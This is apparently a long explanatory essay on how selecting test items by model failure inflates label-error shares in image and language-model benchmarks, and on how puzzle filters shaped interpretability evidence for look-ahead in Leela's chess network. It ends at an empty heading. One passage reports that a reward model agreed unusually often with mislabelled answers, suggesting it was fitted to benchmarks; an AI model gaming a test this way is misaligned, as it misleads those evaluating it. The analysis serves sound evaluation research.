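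Of the original labels, 11.1% are wrong. ResNet-50, an ordinary classifier, is marked wrong on a quarter of the photographs, and 28% of those have a wrong label. Only 1,892 photographs are marked wrong for all 66 classifiers in Guo's main group, and 61% of those have a wrong label. Another 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects, so a classifier that names a different object is marked wrong. Only 11% are correctly labelled photographs of a single object, which is the kind of item a hard test should contain.

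These numbers also show why stricter filters select a larger share of mislabelled photographs. ResNet-50 fails on about a quarter of all the photographs, and 28% of those failures are mislabelled, which is 7% of the total. Since 11.1% of all the photographs are mislabelled, ResNet-50 fails on about 63% of the mislabelled ones, compared with about 20% of the correctly labelled ones. All 66 classifiers fail on about 21% of the mislabelled photographs and about 1.6% of the correctly labelled ones. A wrong label therefore makes a photograph about three times as likely to pass a filter that requires ResNet-50 to fail, and more than twelve times as likely to pass one that requires all 66 classifiers to fail.

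Guo found that, as a rule of thumb, each time a filter halves the number of remaining photographs, the share with wrong labels grows by a factor of about 1.4. The factor is 1.34 when the filter adds more models and 1.49 when it requires one model to fail on more views of the same photograph. ResNet-50 misclassifies 25% of the photographs, and 28% of those have wrong labels. All 66 classifiers misclassify 3.8% of the photographs, which is about 2.7 halvings from 25%. The rule therefore predicts that 28% × 1.34^2.7, or 62%, of these have wrong labels, close to the measured 61%. That agreement is expected because Guo fitted the curve to filters like these. The curve's predictions for two other families of classifiers are stronger evidence, with an average error of 2.4 percentage points. However, all of these tests used the same photographs, and the rule must eventually fail because a share can't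 exceed 100%.

The curve also fails in some cases. The filter behind ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers get wrong, let the model choose among only 200 of the 1,000 classes. When Guo applied that filter to the relabelled photographs, 2.3% of them survived. The curve predicted that 60% of the survivors would have wrong labels, but only 24% did. Limiting the choice of answers had reduced the number of survivors without making the filter any better at selecting photographs with wrong labels.

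By contrast, the curve was too low for ImageNet-V2, the replacement test set from the previous section. Of the photographs that all 66 classifiers got wrong, 67% were mislabelled, compared with a prediction of 46%. The curve was also too low for the strictest filters on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in which only 0.8% of labels are wrong. About half of the few images that its best classifiers got wrong were mislabelled. Guo's explanation is that good classifiers hardly ever miss a correctly labelled image in CIFAR-10. In the formula, a is so close to 100% that even a tiny e can produce half of the failures.

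Careful checking by people can undo the effect. For ImageNet-A, people selected clear photographs after the filtering. One person later relabelled a sample of the published set for Guo and found wrong labels on 10%, about the same as in ImageNet as a whole. In ImageNet-Hard, another set of photographs that a model got wrong, 32% of the photographs taken from ImageNet have no correct label. When Guo rescored these ImageNet photographs against corrected labels, no top-ten model moved more than two places, so the faulty labels did little harm to the ranking. They would do far more harm to a study of why models fail, because they would account for a large part of the failures.

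### Label errors in tests of language models

For language models, the assumed error rate of 3% is realistic only for some tests. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) covers 73 multiple-choice questions, mostly from established statistics exams. The researchers checked every question that at most one model answered correctly and found two wrong official answers, just under 3% of the 73. The other questions they checked were hard, depended on an image, or referred to other exam questions that the models couldn't see. By contrast, *SALUS* (2026) reports that a manual review of 200 randomly chosen tasks from BIRD, a test of translating questions into database queries, found errors in 34% of them.

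The share of model errors that come from faulty questions varies widely between benchmarks. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples from fifteen older benchmarks by inspecting every question that at least one of several leading models got wrong. On SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, 77% of the models' errors came from faulty questions. The share was 48% on GSM8K, which has harder, school-level word problems, and 5% on high-school mathematics questions from the MMLU test.

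GSM8K is a useful check on the formula. Vendrow and colleagues found 27 faulty questions in their sample of 300, so e is 9%. Removing them reduced the average number of errors per model from 10.1 to 5.2, so the average model failed only about five of the 27, which puts f at 18%, far below 95%. Many of the faulty questions were ambiguous or contradictory, and the models may have read them as their writers intended, or may have seen the published answers in training. Faulty questions still caused nearly half of all failures, because the models got about 98% of the sound questions right. The sample could contain more faulty questions, since the method can't find one if every model gives the official answer.

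OpenAI found a similar share of flawed items in a very different kind of benchmark when it audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The benchmark has 500 programming tasks, and automatic tests decide whether a model's solution works. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is at least 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The 59.4% figure can't be applied to the full set, because OpenAI chose the tasks by failure, and the formula predicts that flaws will be concentrated there.

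The formula also predicts that failures by strong models point to label errors more reliably than failures by weak ones. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found this pattern with 114 models and about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. When they ranked items by how many of the 114 models disagreed with the official answer, 73.5% of the top 200 were mislabelled. The share rose to 91.5% when they counted only the ten most capable models.

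Their own method did slightly better, at 95%. For each item, it estimates how the chance of giving the official answer changes with a model's general ability, and it flags items on which more capable models are less likely to give that answer. It flagged 874 items, of which 81% were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. Land and Bikel got these judgements mainly from GPT-5.4, a strong language model, and not from people. They note that its judgements are not independent of the disagreement among strong models that the method detects. If strong models all choose the same plausible wrong answer, the method will flag a sound item, and GPT-5.4 may well wrongly judge it to be faulty.

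### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Several features of Humanity's Last Exam made label errors more likely. Its questions had to stump strong models, and few people could check the answers. Reviewers also spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer in full, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse, which develops AI agents for scientific research, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with one of its agents and independent experts. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, and the rest depended on interpretation. The organisers had already offered rewards for reporting errors and asked students to solve a sample of questions in full.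 They later did their own check and estimated an error rate of 18%.

Zhai and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 as they stood, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Not all the corrections affect a model's score, because some concern only the worked solution that accompanies the answer. On text-only questions whose wording or official answer needed correcting, the models scored between 8% and 20% before the corrections, so f was between 80% and 92%, and they scored between 43% and 52% afterward.

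The published scores allow an estimate of e. For five of the seven models in the results table, the gain on the whole text-only set was about 26% of the gain on the corrected questions, so the corrected questions must make up about 26% of the set. This means about 260 of the 1,000 items had a faulty question or answer. Gemini 3 Pro failed 211 of these and 596 items in total, so items with known errors account for about 35% of its failures, only moderately more than their 26% share of the test. Most of its failures were on the other items because it got just 48% of those right. If a model got 90% of the other items right and did no better than Gemini on the faulty ones, about three quarters of its failures would be on items with known errors.

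Both figures are uncertain. This calculation treats the 689 unsettled questions as sound, though many may not be. On the other hand, Zhai and colleagues used answers from several models as evidence when they looked for errors and wrote corrections. They were less likely to notice a wrong official answer if the models happened to give the same one, which would make f look too high, and some corrections may be biased towards the models' answers. The audits all found a large error rate, but their estimates differ.

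### Real failures among the faulty items

Label errors don't explain every failure on an old test. Guo took the photographs that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers had got wrong and kept only those that both relabelling projects agreed showed a single, correctly labelled object. Other classifiers scored 44% on these, up from 22% before the filtering. The filtering removed some of the apparent difficulty, but these classifiers still got more than half of the remaining photographs wrong.

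Vendrow and colleagues found that nearly every model they tested still made mistakes on most of the cleaned benchmarks, apart from the simplest arithmetic. Some of these mistakes reveal more about a model's method than a correct answer would. In one problem, a school has 67 classrooms with 66 students each, and each bus seats 6. A June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 by 6 to get 737, then rounded up to 738 because a fraction of a bus is impossible, although 737 is a whole number. When the researchers generated more problems of this kind whose answers were prime, the model made the same mistake in 20% of them. This looks like a heuristic for bus problems that sometimes overrides the calculation. The researchers could identify it only because someone had first confirmed that the official answer was right.

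Success on mislabelled items can also suggest that a model has been fitted to a benchmark. Land and Bikel judged some items in preference tests to be mislabelled and looked at how reward models, which score other models' responses, did on them. Most reward models agreed with the official answers to these items about 38% of the time, but Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed 78% of the time. A model that judged each pair of responses on its merits would be unlikely to prefer the worse one this often. The Skywork model's training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it towards them. Land and Bikel could not tell which, because the training data are not public.

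## Look-ahead in a chess network, studied on filtered puzzles

Wrong official answers are less of a problem in chess than in the benchmarks above, because engines much stronger than Leela's network can check each winning line. A chess study can therefore show how selection affects a conclusion about mechanisms when the answers are correct. Jenner and colleagues filtered a large collection of puzzles, then picked one altered board for each remaining puzzle to use in activation patching.

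### Leela's network

Leela's network is a transformer, like most current language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Leela's network treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token. Its 15 layers update the lists one after another. In each layer, 24 attention heads pass information between squares, and then a further step processes each square separately. The network has about 109 million parameters.

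An attention head assigns each ordered pair of squares a number, called an attention entry, that sets how much information the first square receives from the second. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, and the whole network has about 1.5 million. A researcher can set one entry to zero to block information from the second square to the first within that head, leaving everything else alone.

After the last layer, the network scores each move using only the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also keep information about future moves on the squares those moves involve. Their experiments test this guess, so they could miss any look-ahead that Leela stores elsewhere.

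The team ran the network without the engine's search program, so any look-ahead had to happen in one pass through the 15 layers. A bot that uses a slightly smaller Leela network, also without search, has reached ratings over 2600 on Lichess, far above most amateurs. The network in the study learned to imitate the results of tree searches that an earlier version had run. This training rewards look-ahead, but it equally rewards any other pattern that predicts the search results.

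The team changed the network in one respect. The original takes the last eight board positions as input, but an altered board has no real history, so they trained the network further until it gave the same output without the earlier positions. The new version was as strong as the original, and the team had the impression that its internal mechanisms had changed little.

### How the team chose its puzzles

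Jenner and colleagues count each side's turn as a separate move, so the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. In the earlier knight puzzle, the first move is knight to g6, the second is the pawn's capture, and the third is rook to h4. The best sequence of moves for both sides is called the principal variation.

The study started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles whose principal variation has at least three moves. In each puzzle, the player has an advantage and only one move keeps it. Every puzzle therefore has a definite answer and a known continuation, but the set leaves out positions with several good moves and positions in which the player is defending, which make up much of an ordinary game.

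The first filter used the small reference network, Little Demon 2, which has 390,000 parameters. The team wanted to remove puzzles that simple heuristics can solve, so they discarded a puzzle if this network gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the principal variation. Lichess rates its puzzles by how human players do on them, but the team thought a network's failures were a better guide to what is hard for networks.

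This rule applies to every move the player makes, so it is stricter than it may seem. Suppose a puzzle begins with a surprising sacrifice and ends with a checkmate that even the small network finds when given the position just before it. The team would have discarded this puzzle because the final move is too easy. But look-ahead would help here, since a network that represented the position after the sacrifice could easily find the remaining moves. The filter therefore removes some positions that need look-ahead as well as many that don't.

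The second filter kept a puzzle only if Leela gave at least 50% probability to each of the player's moves, with each position along the line presented separately. Researchers know which future moves to look for inside Leela when it solves a puzzle, whereas when it fails, it may be representing any of many wrong lines, or none. But the filter excludes every case in which Leela looked ahead and still chose a wrong move, as well as cases in which it ranked the right move first with a probability below 50%, so the results can't show how reliable Leela's look-ahead is.

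The third filter required the small network to assign the opponent's reply at least 50% probability, so that there would be a single third move to look for. This removed positions where the opponent has a real choice, which is where comparing several continuations would be most useful. The filter therefore makes it easier to find look-ahead along one line and harder to find search.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, and the first filter removed most of the others. When Sandmann and colleagues later applied the same criteria, they got a similar number, 23,601. Cruz, who reused the original puzzles, gives the thresholds for the small network as 5% for the player's first move and 70% for the reply. These differ somewhat from the published rules but would serve the same purposes.

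Jenner and colleagues say that they set the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not tune them on their interpretability results. But they had already seen some results when they decided to filter with a weak network. In the forum post about the project, they describe promising results on ordinary tactical puzzles, but with a lot of noise and often small effects. They write that discarding the puzzles the weak network could solve made the results "instantly cleaner".

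The paper's averages therefore overstate the results for Lichess puzzles in general. The post suggests that many of the discarded puzzles were easy to solve by pattern matching. That is probably right, but the weaker results on unfiltered puzzles are also evidence about how much Leela depends on these mechanisms.

### How the team chose the altered boards

The team wanted each altered board to contain a change that look-ahead would detect and simple heuristics would mostly ignore. For each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving some other piece to an empty square. It then applied three rules:

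- Leela's probability for the original winning move has to fall below 10%. Otherwise, the two boards would give similar outputs and patching would have little effect.
- The small network's log odds for that move may fall by at most 0.2, for example from a probability of 5% to about 4%. This removes obvious changes, such as a new enemy pawn that attacks the square where the piece lands.
- The player's position may not become much better. Some changes spoil the original move only because they offer something else, such as a free queen.

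Among the boards that passed, the program chose the one that changed the small network's move probabilities least. In the knight puzzle, the altered square is h6, which lies between h4, the rook's future square, and the king on h8.

These rules could produce part of the result. Sandmann and colleagues point out that the puzzle filters don't select for look-ahead mechanisms, so the filters did not build in the effects found on the puzzles. Similarly, no rule for choosing the altered boards refers to Leela's internal activity. But selecting by output can indirectly favour some mechanisms. If a change ruins a sacrifice without worsening a weak network's assessment of it, it often does so by interfering with the follow-up. The chosen boards are therefore especially likely to differ from the originals in whether the third move works.

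An invented example shows how this can affect an average. Suppose 40 of the candidate changes ruin the winning move. Fifteen of them interfere with the third move, and 25 do something more obvious. Patching the third move's square lowers the log odds by 3 in the first group and doesn't change them in the second. If researchers chose among the 40 at random, the average effect would be about 1.1. If they first used the small network's reaction to exclude 20 of the 25 obvious changes, the average would be about 2.3, even though the network being studied is the same.

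The selection rules may have made the effect larger, but they don't explain why it appears on the square of a future move. For Leela's choice of move to change, information about the altered square must influence the score of the first move. In this architecture, one attention head could carry that information directly from h6 to g6, and the selection rules don't require it to pass through h4. A multi-move pattern could still explain why the effect appears there, as discussed earlier.

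### Activity on the third move's square

Jenner and colleagues patched one square in one layer at a time and measured the drop in the log odds of the correct first move. In the early layers, the altered square had to matter most, because the two boards start out identical everywhere else. In the late layers, the first move's target square (where the piece lands) mattered most, because the network is built to score the move there. In the middle layers, the largest effects often came from the third move's target square.

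In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to about 13%. As a baseline, the team took the largest effect in each puzzle among the other 61 squares, leaving out the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves. These maxima averaged 0.55, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to about 37%. The baseline is demanding because it can use a different square in every puzzle, while the third move's target is fixed in advance.

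The squares of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect. The team suggests the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to matter. Another possibility is that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse. The squares that pieces leave also mattered much less than the squares they land on, and the team doesn't know why.

The experiments gave similar results when repeated with Leela's value output (its estimated probability of winning) in place of its policy output (its choice of move). This shows that the effects aren't limited to the policy output. But it isn't independent confirmation, because the two outputs share nearly all of the network's computation.

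### Attention heads

The team next patched the attention heads one at a time. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other. In 29.8% of the puzzles, its largest attention entry carried information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. In the knight puzzle, that is from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues describe this as moving information "backward in time", since it goes from a later move to an earlier one.

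They tested this by setting that single entry to zero. The log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 entries in the same head together had a much smaller effect. This is good evidence that the connection matters in some positions. The evidence doesn't depend on the altered boards, because the ablation uses only the original puzzle, although the altered boards did lead the team to this head.

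More than 10% of the kept puzzles amounts to at least 2,250 positions, which is plenty to establish that the connection exists and has an effect. In most of the other puzzles, cutting the connection had an effect smaller than 1.5. Leela may look ahead in those puzzles in other ways, or find the move without looking ahead.

Other heads follow the movement of a particular type of piece. By inspecting random positions, the team identified 22 of the 360 heads that mostly connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 for bishop moves and 29 for rook moves. They suspected that Leela uses these heads partly to work out what a piece would do after it reaches a future square.

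To test this, they took puzzles with more than three moves, so that the solution continued after the third. If the third move was a rook move, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of its target square, except to the square the rook would come from. They left that connection because they wanted the network to still represent the move and lose only its consequences. The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles.

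This ablation is much larger than the one in L12H12. For a rook move it removes 63 entries in each of 29 heads, or 1,827 in all, so some damage would not be surprising. The controls address this concern well. The same ablation had little effect in the heads for other piece types, or when it used a random square. The damage therefore depends on the match between the square and the type of piece that will arrive there. Jenner and colleagues add that these heads probably have many simpler uses, and that look-ahead probably involves other heads they didn't identify.

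These measurements all show that a component contributes to Leela's preference for a move, but not how many puzzles Leela would fail without it. A fall of 1.5 in log odds, for example, lowers a move's probability from 99% to only 96%, and Leela still plays it.

### Reading the third move from the activations

For the third finding, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to predict where the player's piece would land on the third move. The probe compares the activations on the first move's target square with those on each of the 64 squares, then gives each square a probability of being the third move's target. They modelled this comparison on how L12H12 computes its attention entries. They trained the probe on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest.

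The probe was most accurate after layer 12, where it chose the right square 92% of the time. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. Random guessing among 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time, so even the random network preserves some useful information about the board. The gap between 15% and 92% shows that training made the third move much easier to read from Leela. Sandmann and colleagues got 90% when they repeated the test on their 23,601 puzzles.

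The filters help make such high accuracy possible. The probe receives the first move's target square, even the small network predicts the second move, and only one winning move follows, so the first move nearly determines the third. If the opponent had two equally likely replies, each requiring a different response, no probe could predict the right square more than half the time, even if Leela represented both lines perfectly. A lower score on such positions therefore wouldn't show that Leela had stopped looking ahead. The 92% was measured on forced lines, so it doesn't show that Leela usually represents its next move this clearly.

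The random network is also a rather weak baseline for the claim about look-ahead. It shows that the probe's accuracy doesn't come entirely from the probe itself. But training gives Leela many ordinary chess features, such as which squares are attacked and how exposed the king is, and these might help a probe guess where the winning move will land. The probe alone would therefore be weak evidence, but the ablation results make this less worrying because they show that Leela uses information from that square.

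### What the filter did to the puzzles

The first two moves land on the same square in 83% of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection. Jenner and colleagues suggest that sacrifices may be especially hard for the small network.

These percentages imply that a puzzle was about five and a half times as likely to pass the filters if the opponent's reply was a capture on the square the player had just moved to. Of the 900,000 puzzles, about 423,000 have the two moves on the same square, and about 18,700 of those (4.4%) passed. Of the other 477,000, about 3,800 (0.8%) passed.

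This matters because the effects in Leela were generally much stronger on puzzles where the squares were the same. On the other 17% of puzzles, most results had the same pattern with smaller effects. But the main comparison reversed for the head L12H12, where cutting the connection from the third move's square to the first move's square did less damage than cutting all the other connections. The team notes that this compares one connection with 4,095 others, and suggests that L12H12 may be doing something different in these positions.

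When the first two moves share a square, an effect that seems to come from the first might come from the second. In puzzles where the squares differ, the second move's square had no unusual importance, and cutting the connection from the third move's square to the second's had even less effect than cutting the connection to the first's. So the first move's square is probably the one that matters.

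The change in the mix of puzzles directly affects the averages. If patching the third move's square lowered the log odds by 1.0 when the first two squares differ (an invented figure), the filtered set's average drop of 1.88 would imply a drop of about 2.06 when they are the same. With the original proportions, 47% the same and 53% different, the average would be about 1.5. The true figure for the original collection would probably be lower, because this calculation corrects only for the excess of captures, and the puzzles that the small network could solve may differ from the rest in many other ways.

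Jenner and colleagues conclude that some form of look-ahead plays an important role in many tactically complex positions. They acknowledge that they do not describe precisely how the look-ahead works, did not test whether Leela compares different lines, and studied only unusually complex positions. They also warn that chess may favour look-ahead more than other tasks do. The phrase "existence proof" comes from the June 2024 preprint. The abstract of the published version calls the findings "clear evidence" of learned look-ahead, although the experiments in the main text are essentially the same.

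### Sorting the puzzles by type

Cruz started from the difference between the two groups of puzzles and divided the set further. He gave each puzzle a code that records which moves land on the same square. In a 112 puzzle, the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands elsewhere. In a 123 puzzle, all three squares are different. Results for three-move puzzles varied a lot between types.

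| Type | What happens | Effect of patching the third move's square | Heads that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player then moves elsewhere | Largest | L12H12 |
| 123 | All three moves land on different squares | Intermediate | None |
| 122 | The opponent moves elsewhere, and the player captures there | Smallest | None |
| 111 | All three moves land on one square | Inseparable from the first move's square | L11H10 and L11H13 |

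L12H12 thus stood out in the original study in large part because so many of the puzzles were of the 112 type. If the filter had mostly kept 123 puzzles, the team might not have noticed any single head. They might have concluded that look-ahead was spread thinly across the network or was too weak to detect.

Whether the line ends in checkmate also matters. In puzzles that end in mate, head L12H12 contributes more to moving information back from later moves, while L12H17 contributes more in longer puzzles that don't. An average over all puzzles therefore depends on how many end in mate and how many begin with a sacrifice.

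Cruz then studied moves five and seven, both made by the player. The fifth move's square had a strong effect in 11223 puzzles, where the opponent captures on both of its first two moves and the player then moves to a new square. It had almost no effect in 11233 puzzles, where the fifth move captures a piece that the opponent has just moved. Similarly, the third move's square had a stronger effect in 112 puzzles than in 122 puzzles. Cruz suggests that Leela applies similar mechanisms at different distances into the future, instead of learning a separate rule for each.

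That would be a more general ability than a collection of unrelated patterns, and the regularity across many types of puzzle is evidence for it. But Cruz formed the hypothesis from these same results, so they test it less strongly than new puzzles would. There are also exceptions. For example, L12H12 does not behave as the hypothesis predicts in 12334 puzzles, and the ordering holds only partly for the seventh move.

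The evidence for the seventh move is weak. Few puzzles were long enough, so Cruz had to relax the filters to get a set of about 2,200. In this set, the small network could give the first move a probability of up to 20%, and he placed no condition on the probability it gave the opponent's reply. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect in most puzzle types. In the type he examined most closely, a probe for that square did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. Cruz describes the seventh move as near the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

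His probes also recovered the opponent's moves with high accuracy, although patching the squares of those moves had no strong effect. Leela may use this information in a way that patching one square can't detect, or it may hardly use it.

### Evidence on alternative lines

Jenner and colleagues had followed one line in each puzzle. To test whether Leela handles more than one, Cruz selected positions where it gave each of two first moves at least 30% probability and was confident about how both lines would continue. The two lines could not share important squares, and the main line could not end in mate. He also kept the requirement that the puzzle be hard for the small network. Around 600 of about 4 million Lichess puzzles met these conditions, or roughly one in 6,700.

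Patching the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. The altered boards in this experiment made both first moves worse, so the patch removed support for one line while leaving the other mostly intact. Leela's choice between the two first moves therefore depended on information about a later move in each line. In another experiment, L12H12 seemed to carry information back along each line separately, with little exchange between them. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that in a newer Leela network the internal pathways for rival candidate moves run largely in parallel.

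This goes beyond look-ahead along a single line and is some evidence for search. It isn't decisive, because the policy output turns the scores of all moves into probabilities that add up to 100%, so lowering the score of B automatically raises the probability of A. Leela could be evaluating two continuations and comparing them, or recognising two separate patterns, each of which raises the score of its own first move. The effects were also smaller than in the single-line experiments, and the four puzzle types that Cruz plotted had between 36 and 111 puzzles each.

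Cruz also wanted positions with two different first moves that each force mate on the player's next turn, but he found none among the 4 million Lichess puzzles. He suggested that such positions may be extremely rare and may never have appeared in Leela's training. A simpler explanation is that a collection that requires a single winning move would exclude them however common they were. Cruz composed a few by hand. Leela sometimes chose neither mate, even in fairly simple positions. L12H12 connected the relevant squares within each line, and this time it also connected squares from one line to the other. With so few examples, it is hard to tell whether the connections between lines reflect a comparison of the two or confusion in an unfamiliar kind of position.

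Cruz says he cannot determine whether Leela's behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. He proposes that future work use positions that were not in the training data, or versions of chess with slightly different rules.

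## The same question on other chess positions

When Jenner's paper was new, a commenter had already tried a version of Cruz's proposal. The commenter had suggested multi-move patterns as an alternative to look-ahead, objected that the paper's measurements could not distinguish the two, and tested Leela on composed chess problems, which people invent rather than take from games. The two explanations differ mainly in how far they generalise. A look-ahead algorithm runs the same steps on any position, so it should cope with unusual ones and need fewer examples to learn. A network that relies on patterns has to see many versions of each one before it learns every detail that must hold. Composed problems are unusual positions, and their composers try to make the first move hard to guess.

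### A test with composed problems

The commenter downloaded 193,704 problems from the website of the Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition, and removed those that used invented rules or had solutions that Stockfish, a strong search-based engine, did not confirm. In the remaining 54,424 problems, White moves and wins. Often White's advantage is so large that several moves win and the difficulty is finding the fastest mate, which Leela's training does not reward. The commenter therefore kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move, of which 1,274 were forced mates in fewer than ten moves.

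This filter kept 3.5% of the confirmed problems, so it was nearly as strict as the one Jenner's team had used. It probably also left many problems in which White is level or behind in material, because several moves usually win when White is far ahead. A network that evaluates positions by material will rate White's chances in these problems as poor, even though White has a forced win. Such problems suit the test because a high estimate is hard to explain unless the network has taken the solution into account, but selecting them makes the results a poor guide to ordinary positions.

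The test compares Leela's policy output with its value output. The two share nearly all of the network's computation, so information that determines one is at least available to the other. If Leela gives up its queen because it has found a forced mate, the value output should also predict a near-certain win. If it gives up the queen only because sacrifices near an exposed king often work, the predicted chance of winning may stay low. A correct move alone could be a lucky guess, but this is much less likely when the value output also confidently predicts a win.

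Leela found the first move in slightly more than half of the problems. Its average predicted chance of winning was about 40% on the mates it solved, regardless of how long the mate took, and about 30% on the mates it missed. When White was very far behind in material, the prediction fell to zero even if Leela had chosen the right move, whereas a person who found a forced mate would stop caring about the material.

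A 10-point gap could mean that Leela detects the mate in roughly one out of seven of the problems it solves. This assumes that Leela predicts a certain win whenever it detects the mate and otherwise predicts 30%, as it does on the problems it misses, which gives an average of 40%. The true share could be lower if, as the commenter noted, the gap comes from differences between the solved and unsolved problems, such as their material balance.

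Leela also solved the deeper mates more often than the shallow ones, whereas a person or an engine that searches has more trouble with longer mates. The commenter's explanation was that the composer of a short problem has to put the surprise into the first move, while a longer problem leaves room for it later. The first move therefore becomes more natural as problems get longer, which makes length a poor measure of how much calculation a problem needs. The result is still informative, because Cruz put the limit of Leela's look-ahead near the seventh move, counting both sides, and a mate in five takes nine. If Leela does best on mates that extend beyond its look-ahead, something other than look-ahead must be finding many of the first moves.

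The commenter concluded that deliberate calculation might contribute occasionally but could not explain much of Leela's success at solving puzzles or predicting results. But the test does not address the original objection very well. A network that detected a complete mating pattern, with all the squares it requires, should also predict a win, so the low predictions count against multi-move patterns about as much as against look-ahead. They better fit a third explanation, which is close to how the commenter described the results: Leela detects several promising features of the position and picks a natural attacking move without establishing that it wins.

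### Lucky first moves and the choice of filter

Jenner replied that the problems were probably so hard that Leela often found the first move partly by luck, because the move looked natural. To avoid this, his team had removed the puzzles that the small network could solve. He predicted that the small network would assign a fair probability to the right first moves in the composed problems. He also expected Leela to be much less confident on them than on his team's puzzles, to go wrong later in the line fairly often, and to show smaller effects in the patching and ablation experiments. He said the prediction about confidence was easy to make, since his team had selected puzzles on which Leela was confident.

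The commenter considered filtering the puzzles with a weaker model but decided against it, because they expected critics to say that they had collected puzzles that transformers are bad at and then shown that bigger transformers are bad at them too.

Both arguments are sound, because Jenner and the commenter wanted to support opposite conclusions. Jenner wanted to show that Leela detects tactics. Removing puzzles with easy first moves makes Leela less likely to do well by accident, so a positive result is stronger evidence. The commenter wanted to show that Leela mostly doesn't calculate, but a network is more likely to do badly on puzzles that another network fails, so a negative result is weaker evidence. The small network's different design reduces this problem but does not remove it.

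Keeping the easy first moves also made the 40% average harder to interpret, because it combines problems that Leela guessed with any that it understood, without separate counts. The commenter could have learned more by running the small network on all 1,895 problems and reporting the ones it solved separately from the ones it failed. Suppose the small network found 40% of the first moves and Leela found 52%. If Leela guessed as well as the small network, the earlier formula for guessing implies that Leela found the tactic in 20% of the problems.

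By the end of the exchange, they disagreed less. Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength. But he did not think the test had ruled out a larger part, because composed problems are also a narrow selection. The commenter still thought that a network moving from patterns to an algorithm should reach a turning point, after which it discards stored knowledge it no longer needs. Small networks do something like this on some toy tasks. Jenner did not see a sharp turning point, but he would probably have put Leela below it, because he expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns.

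Neither Jenner nor the commenter could think of an experiment for which they would clearly predict different results. The commenter suggested training Leela further on help mates, in which both sides cooperate to reach checkmate. A general ability to look ahead should help there, unlike patterns for beating an opponent. But Jenner also expected Leela to learn help mates faster than a new network would, mainly because of something closer to pattern recognition, so faster learning would not have settled the question.

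### Agreement between Leela's two outputs

Sandmann and colleagues later published figures that bear on this dispute, using Lichess puzzles that the small network finds hard, selected with the same filters as Jenner's team used. Leela's value output gives the player a 63.0% chance of winning on average across the 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves. The average is 21.6% across the 8,648 puzzles where an intermediate layer has the right move but the final output does not. The gap is about 41 points, compared with 10 for the composed mates.

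The wider gap fits Jenner's argument that the filter removes lucky guesses. But the filter may explain only part of the difference, because these puzzles also come from real games, which are closer to Leela's training, and Leela had to be confident on the solved ones. Even on these puzzles, which were chosen to favour look-ahead, Leela gives the player little better than a 60% chance in positions that are almost always winning.

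The two outputs can also agree for a reason unrelated to look-ahead. Ideally, the value of a position is the average value of the positions Leela's moves lead to, weighted by the probability of each move. Leela's training does not impose this rule directly, but Sandmann and colleagues found that the weighted average is fairly close to the value output. The average is 23.0% for the unsolved puzzles, compared with a value output of 21.6%, and 70.4% for the solved ones, compared with 63.0%. If Leela puts a high probability on a winning move, for whatever reason, its estimate of winning will tend to be high too.

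This suggests another possible interpretation of the 40% on composed problems. Suppose Leela gives the right move a probability of 35%, more than any other move, and its value output gives a 90% chance of winning after that move and 10% after the others. The problem counts as solved, but the weighted average is 0.35 × 90% + 0.65 × 10%, or 38%. In this invented case, the estimate is low because Leela puts 65% of the probability on other moves. Learning more about how Leela chose the move would require comparing problems on which the policy output was equally confident.

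### Solutions that disappear in the final layers

Jenner's team discarded the puzzles that Leela gets wrong. Sandmann and colleagues studied 8,648 such failures in the same 15-layer network. They call these "forgotten puzzles" because the network ranks the right move first at some intermediate layer but ranks another move above it by the end.

The researchers read a move from an intermediate layer by setting the contributions of all later layers to zero, keeping the steps that rescale the activations, and passing the result through the usual policy output. The moves improve with depth. In a tournament between these readouts, the rating was 351 for the input, 1670 for the last intermediate layer and 2268 for the complete network.

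In one forgotten puzzle, the player can sacrifice the queen with a capture on c8 and then mate on the back rank. The right move has a probability of 73% about a third of the way through the network, 54% just before the last layer, and 29% in the output, where a different queen capture, on a7, has 64%. When Sandmann and colleagues used the value output to evaluate the position after each move, it predicted a certain win after the sacrifice and a 99% chance of losing after the capture on a7. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value output also rates the position after the right move higher than the position after Leela's move.

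#### Signs of look-ahead in failed puzzles

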